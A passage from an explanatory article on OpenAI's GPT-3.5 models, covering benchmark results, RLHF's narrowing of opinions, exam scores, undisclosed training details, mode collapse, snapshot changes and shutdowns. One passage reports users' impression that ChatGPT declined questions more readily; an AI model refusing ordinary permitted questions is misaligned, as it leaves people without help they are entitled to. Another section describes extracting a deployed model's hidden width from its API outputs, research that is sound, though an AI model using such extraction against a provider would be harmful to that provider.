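The researchers also altered the test sentences with a tool called TextFlint and found no consistent improvement in robustness from one model to the next. In one of these tests, adding a sentence to the text cut text-davinci-003's zero-shot score from 64% to 34%, roughly the level of guessing.

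These tests don't measure what RLHF aims to improve, because each question has a correct label and a clear, complete answer scores no higher than a one-word answer. In OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments, human judges clearly preferred the RLHF model's answers to those of a model with only supervised fine-tuning. According to Fu and colleagues, users in late 2022 noticed that text-davinci-003 wrote longer answers than text-davinci-002, and that ChatGPT wrote even longer ones, was more balanced on political subjects and was more willing to decline a question. Fu and colleagues acknowledged that these were impressions, because ChatGPT wasn't yet available through the API for systematic testing.

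### A narrower range of opinions

RLHF also had an effect that accuracy scores don't measure. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. For each question, they compared the probability that the model assigned to each option with the share of respondents who had chosen it.

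Their measure of similarity on a question is

1 − W / (N − 1),

where N is the number of options and W is the smallest average distance, in steps along the scale, that one would have to move the model's probability to match the people's answers. Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and people split evenly between the first two. A model that puts everything on the first option has to move half its probability by one step, so W is 0.5 and the similarity is 1 − 0.5/3 ≈ 0.83. If the model put everything on the last option, W would be 2.5 and the similarity only 0.17.

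Average similarity to the answers of four political groups fell with fine-tuning:

| Group | GPT-3 | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Moderate | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Liberal | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Very liberal | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

RLHF is the main difference between the last two columns. It made the model less like each of these groups, and the drop was largest for the very conservative. The first two columns show that FeedME had a similar effect on GPT-3, so fine-tuning without reinforcement learning can do this too.

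The general loss of similarity arose because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, whereas people disagree even within a political group. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers resembled the most common answer among liberals and moderates, as though everybody in those groups held it. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which no real group of Democrats would. Prompting models to answer as a member of a particular group usually made their answers slightly more like that group's, but they still matched some groups better than others.

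This would matter a lot to a researcher using the model to simulate a survey, and much less to someone who wanted help with an email. The study covers only American opinion and only multiple-choice questions, and leaves open whether the same leanings appear in ordinary conversation.

### Dialogue training

In the Fudan tests, gpt-3.5-turbo scored about as well as text-davinci-003 on most tasks. It had the best zero-shot score on two of the three datasets that test whether one sentence follows from another, and on working out what a pronoun refers to. It did worse on reading comprehension and on labelling parts of speech. Ye and colleagues suggested that it might be a smaller model, but its answering in full sentences explains part of the gap. On SQuAD 1.1, only about 27% of its answers exactly matched the expected phrase. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised that to about 61%.

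That result also counts against a claim by Fu and colleagues, who thought training ChatGPT to handle conversations had removed nearly all of its ability to learn from examples. They wrote within two weeks of its release and without API access. The later tests show that examples could still change the chat model's answers greatly, at least in form.

### Exams and the comparison with GPT-4

*GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (Bommarito and Katz, December 2022) tested text-davinci-003 on a practice version of the multiple-choice section of the American bar exam, which law graduates must pass to practise. The model got 50.3% of the questions right. Guessing would get 25%, the average student gets 68%, and a pass takes roughly 60%. But the model reached the average passing rate in two subjects, evidence and torts (the law of civil wrongs).

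Bommarito and Katz ran 107 sample exams with different prompts and settings. The 50.3% score comes from the best combination, so it is slightly inflated. Their best prompt asked the model to rank its top three choices. The right answer was among its top two 71% of the time, which suggests that the model knew more law than its first choices showed. Further training on 200 practice questions made it worse. Bommarito and Katz predicted that a language model would soon pass this section.

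OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored near the top 10% of test takers on the full bar exam, including the essays, while GPT-3.5 scored near the bottom 10%.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 85.5% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 48.1% | 67.0% |
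| Bar exam | 213 of 400 (about 10th percentile) | 298 of 400 (about 90th) |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 149 (about 40th percentile) | 163 (about 88th) |
| AP Calculus BC | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The report's main text calls the older model only "GPT-3.5", so these scores can't be assigned to text-davinci-003, the chat model or any other member of the family. This ambiguity matters most for HumanEval, where a base model for completing code and a chat model might score quite differently. The table also lists a system by outside researchers that combined GPT-3.5 with the CodeT method and scored 65.8% on HumanEval, nearly as high as GPT-4 on its own.

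GPT-3.5 scored 57.1% on GSM8K and GPT-4 scored 92.0%. This popular comparison is not entirely fair, because OpenAI had included part of the GSM8K training set in GPT-4's pretraining data, and its table lists chain-of-thought prompting only for GPT-4.

OpenAI also had people compare GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers to 5,214 prompts from users of ChatGPT and the API, without telling them which model had written which answer. The raters preferred GPT-4's answer 70.2% of the time. GPT-3.5 therefore did better on users' prompts than its bar exam result would suggest.

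## What OpenAI disclosed and what outsiders had to infer

OpenAI never published a paper on GPT-3.5. It disclosed some details in blog posts, API documentation and the model index, and outsiders have tried to infer the rest.

| | Stated by OpenAI | Inferred by others | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage | code-davinci-002 led to text-davinci-002, then text-davinci-003 | code-davinci-002 was probably a new model, not an extended GPT-3 | which GPT-3.5 model ChatGPT started from |
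| Training method | FeedME for text-davinci-002, RLHF for text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT | RLHF models may have written some of the answers used in FeedME | settings, and how the data changed between models |
| Size | nothing | about 7 billion active parameters for a 2024 version of gpt-3.5-turbo | the size of every model |
| Compute | a first test run of a new training system | about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations | the true figure |
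| Training data | text and code from before the last quarter of 2021 | possibly two book collections that OpenAI later deleted | sources, amounts and the share of code |
| Labellers | about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, and Kenyan workers for a toxicity filter | – | who ranked ChatGPT's answers, and how many people did so |
| Changes after release | names and shutdown dates of snapshots | shifts in behaviour between snapshots | what OpenAI changed in training |

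### The late naming of GPT-3.5

When OpenAI released text-davinci-002 in March 2022, users generally took it for an update to text-davinci-001, a GPT-3 model, as its name suggested. OpenAI didn't make the name "GPT-3.5" public until it published its model index, around the time it released text-davinci-003 in late November. For about eight months, researchers published results on text-davinci-002 without knowing that it had a different base model from GPT-3.

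People still used the name GPT-3 even after that. Scale AI, which supplied human feedback for text-davinci-003, reviewed the model in *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* On a Microsoft help forum, Yutong answered the question *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?* by quoting the index.

The training method was even easier to get wrong. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) announced that InstructGPT models were now the default on the API, and called RLHF the core technique for training them. A footnote added that the deployed models used a "similar but slightly different training method", to be described in a later publication. The InstructGPT paper followed in March, but it described RLHF. In August, OpenAI called RLHF its main technique for aligning the language models it had deployed. Even the index, which finally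 identified the method as FeedME, called text-davinci-002 an InstructGPT model, so anyone who looked up that name would find a paper about a different method.

People still disagree about whether this was deception. *openai lied about sft vs rlhf*, a post on LessWrong, called it "a pretty definitive case of lying". One reply argued that OpenAI had never explicitly said that text-davinci-002 was the model in the paper, but had done little to correct an easy misreading. The post's author answered that OpenAI had been extremely misleading at the very least, and challenged others to name anyone who had read the documentation correctly.

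Given the footnote, "lying" is too strong a word for the January announcement. The August statement is harder to defend, because the index lists both text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 as FeedME models.

### The "mode collapse" correction

An essay from November 2022 shows the effect of the confusion. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, by a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture who writes as Janus, described text-davinci-002's tendency to give nearly the same answer every time. The model repeatedly answered the question "are bugs real?" by saying that there was no one answer, often assigning more than 99% probability to the next token, while GPT-3's replies varied widely. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, GPT-3 spread its probability fairly evenly, slightly favoring 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97.

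When Janus changed the wording partway through the answer about bugs, the rest of the answer usually fitted the change, then returned to the same ending, that it is up to the individual to decide. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, made little difference at 1.4 and produced incoherent text at 1.9.

The essay's original title blamed RLHF. This was a sensible guess, because a model trained to maximise a score can score higher by concentrating on a few safe answers, whereas supervised training rewards matching the variety in the data. Janus also had an anecdote from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, about a model his team had trained too hard to produce positive text. Its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt.

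Several sources then told Janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. Janus changed the title of *Mysteries of mode collapse*, asked readers to substitute "mystery method" for "RLHF", and published *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* to spread the correction. Janus had discussed the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and had perhaps mistaken their lack of objection for confirmation.

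The essay's observations still held, but they were now unexplained. The essay mainly compared text-davinci-002 with GPT-3, so the differences may have come partly from the new base model, as well as from any habits that FeedME copied from RLHF models.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up from 2023, tested the RLHF model, text-davinci-003. The preference for 97 was gone, and across four prompts the base model's answers were not consistently more varied than those of the fine-tuned models. The follow-up came out months after the index but still got the lineage wrong at first, using GPT-3 as the base model until a reader pointed out that the right comparison was code-davinci-002.

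Another reader found text-davinci-003's poems far more alike than text-davinci-002's, and argued that measuring variation one token at a time could miss this. For example, stories can vary at every word and still all end at a wedding. Santurkar and colleagues' survey results also suggest that RLHF can narrow a model's answers. Most likely, both methods can narrow a model's answers, on different prompts.

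### Size and compute

OpenAI has never stated the size of any GPT-3.5 model. The figure most often given, 175 billion parameters, is the size of the largest GPT-3 model and seems to have carried over with the name. If code-davinci-002 was a new model, as Fu and colleagues argued, there is no particular reason to expect it to be the same size.

*CodeFusion* (Singh, Cambronero and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Microsoft researchers on generating code, includes a table that lists text-davinci-003 as "GPT-3" with 175 billion parameters and gpt-3.5-turbo with 20 billion. Because Microsoft was OpenAI's main partner, many readers took the second number for a leak. Singh and colleagues then withdrew the paper, explaining that they had taken the number from a Forbes article and had no direct knowledge of it. A smaller model could explain the tenfold price cut, but so could a more efficient way of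 running a large one.

In March 2024, two research groups showed that they could estimate a model's width from its API outputs. Width is the length of the list of numbers a model uses to calculate the probabilities of the next token, and larger models tend to be wider. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) tested gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 and found a width of at most 4,600 to 4,650. They guessed that the true figure was 4,096, because designers traditionally choose powers of two and any faulty outputs would have raised the measurement. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters.

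Each step of that estimate could be wrong. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) found that babbage-002, another OpenAI model, had a width of 1,536, so OpenAI doesn't always use powers of two. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledged that gpt-3.5-turbo could have far more than 7 billion parameters if it was a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token. Its size may also have changed over time.

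Carlini and his colleagues also measured the widths of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and gpt-3.5-turbo-1106. OpenAI confirmed both figures but asked the team not to publish them. Neither group measured the GPT-3.5 models from 2022, so even if gpt-3.5-turbo is small, we can infer little about the size of text-davinci-003.

Estimates of compute are no firmer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training runs, lists about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations for GPT-3.5, roughly eight times as many as for GPT-3. A common rule of thumb is that

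training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

but OpenAI has published neither number for GPT-3.5. Epoch AI's figure is useful as a rough indication of scale at most.

### Training data and the deleted books

OpenAI disclosed more about GPT-3's training data than about GPT-3.5's. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, it reported that 16% of the training mix came from two collections called books1 and books2, but it did not say which books they contained.

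The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, later sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. In May 2024, Business Insider reported that OpenAI had deleted both collections, citing newly unsealed filings in the case. The Guild's lawyers said the collections probably contained more than 100,000 published books. OpenAI's lawyers said the company stopped training on them in late 2021 and deleted them in mid-2022 because they were not in use. The two employees who built the collections had left the company.

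The filings tied the collections to GPT-3, but the dates don't rule out their use in GPT-3.5. That model finished training in early 2022, and OpenAI hasn't said when training began. Since the data no longer exist, finding out would require internal records or testimony.

### Who did the labelling

Much of the human work behind these models is undocumented. Scale AI said it provided the feedback for text-davinci-003, but did not say how many people took part or what it paid them. OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT refers only to "human AI trainers".

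The best-documented group of workers labelled text to train a filter that detects toxic content, which OpenAI built into ChatGPT. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in Time that OpenAI had hired the outsourcing firm Sama for this work, and that Sama's workers in Kenya labelled passages describing child sexual abuse, murder and torture, among other things. The contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour, of which the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had left them mentally scarred. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months earlier than planned.

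OpenAI confirmed that Sama's workers had contributed to the filter. It said that classifying harmful material was necessary to keep it out of training data, and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental-health support. Perrigo's report is strong evidence about the filter, but it doesn't show who wrote or ranked ChatGPT's answers.

### Changes between snapshots

OpenAI kept updating gpt-3.5-turbo after its release and gave each version a dated name, such as gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 for the March 2023 version. The plain name "gpt-3.5-turbo" pointed to whichever version was current, so a paper that gives only that name may be about any of several models.

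*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5's accuracy in judging whether a number was prime rose from 7.4% to 86.8%, while GPT-4's fell sharply. The share of GPT-3.5's programs that ran without editing fell from 22% to 2%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that the study had measured behaviour, not capability. Every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would get a perfect score and one that always answered "not prime" would get zero. GPT-3.5 had mostly switched from answering "not prime" to answering "prime". The newer models had also begun to put formatting marks around their code. The marks stopped it from running as pasted, but the study had not checked whether the code was correct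 without them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection defeats the original prime-number result. But when Chen and his colleagues later repeated the test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, GPT-3.5 still did much better in June than in March, so a change of default answer doesn't explain the whole difference. Narayanan and Kapoor also pointed out that a change in behaviour can break a customer's software even if the model is as capable as before.

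### Shutdowns and repeating experiments

OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives the dates on which the company announced each shutdown and cut off access:

| Model | Announced | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 20 March 2023 | 23 March 2023, later relisted for 4 January 2024 |
| text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 | 6 July 2023 | 4 January 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | 13 June 2023 | 13 September 2024 |
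| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 6 November 2023 | 13 September 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 26 September 2025 | 28 September 2026 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 |

The three days' notice for Codex caused the most trouble for researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote at the time that about a hundred papers had used Codex models. After complaints, OpenAI said researchers could apply to keep using the models through its Researcher Access Program. This is presumably why code-davinci-002 appears a second time in the list of shutdowns.

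Researchers needed code-davinci-002, the only base model in the family, to work out what FeedME or RLHF had changed. In a later notice, OpenAI recommended gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as its replacement, but researchers couldn't use that model for this purpose because it had also been trained to follow instructions.

By November 2026, OpenAI's *All models* page marked GPT-3.5 Turbo as shut down. The October shutdown also covered versions that customers had fine-tuned. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer objected that many people had spent a disproportionate amount of time adapting these models to their needs. OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, and says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity afterward.

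OpenAI never released the weights of any GPT-3.5 model, so outsiders can no longer rerun the experiments described in the previous section. If researchers saved the models' answers, others can rescore them and catch mistakes, such as the row of figures that Ye and colleagues seem to have miscopied. Otherwise, only the published scores remain. Running the same test on a newer model can show whether a finding still holds, but it can't confirm the original measurement.

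### The arguments over disclosure

OpenAI gave its reasons for secrecy in March 2023, when it released GPT-4. The GPT-4 Technical Report omitted the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, but safety would become more important as models grew more powerful. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly.

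These reasons concerned GPT-4. The competitive one also applies to GPT-3.5, because a competitor could learn something useful from the size of gpt-3.5-turbo, which largely determines what the model costs to run. The safety argument is weaker for GPT-3.5, since it was less capable than GPT-4 and already in public use.

Critics argue that nobody can check research on a model whose identity or training is hidden. In a 2023 essay, *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, the computer scientist Anna Rogers pointed out that a high score means little if the test questions may have been in the training data. Writing about Codex, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a company that can withdraw a model at will also controls whether anyone can reproduce the research that depends on it. Readers of *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* disagreed about the secrecy. One thought that hiding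 the training details had plausibly done more good than harm, but regretted the effort spent guessing them. Another thought OpenAI should have been transparent from the start.

OpenAI could have disclosed much of what critics wanted with little harm to itself. Janus would have avoided the mistake in the mode-collapse essay if OpenAI had disclosed just the name of the base model and the fact that the training was supervised. OpenAI later published both facts in the index without giving competitors a recipe to follow, and it could have done so when it released text-davinci-002. The case for secrecy is stronger for the model's size, data and training details, but researchers would also need those to explain why GPT-3.5 was better than GPT-3.
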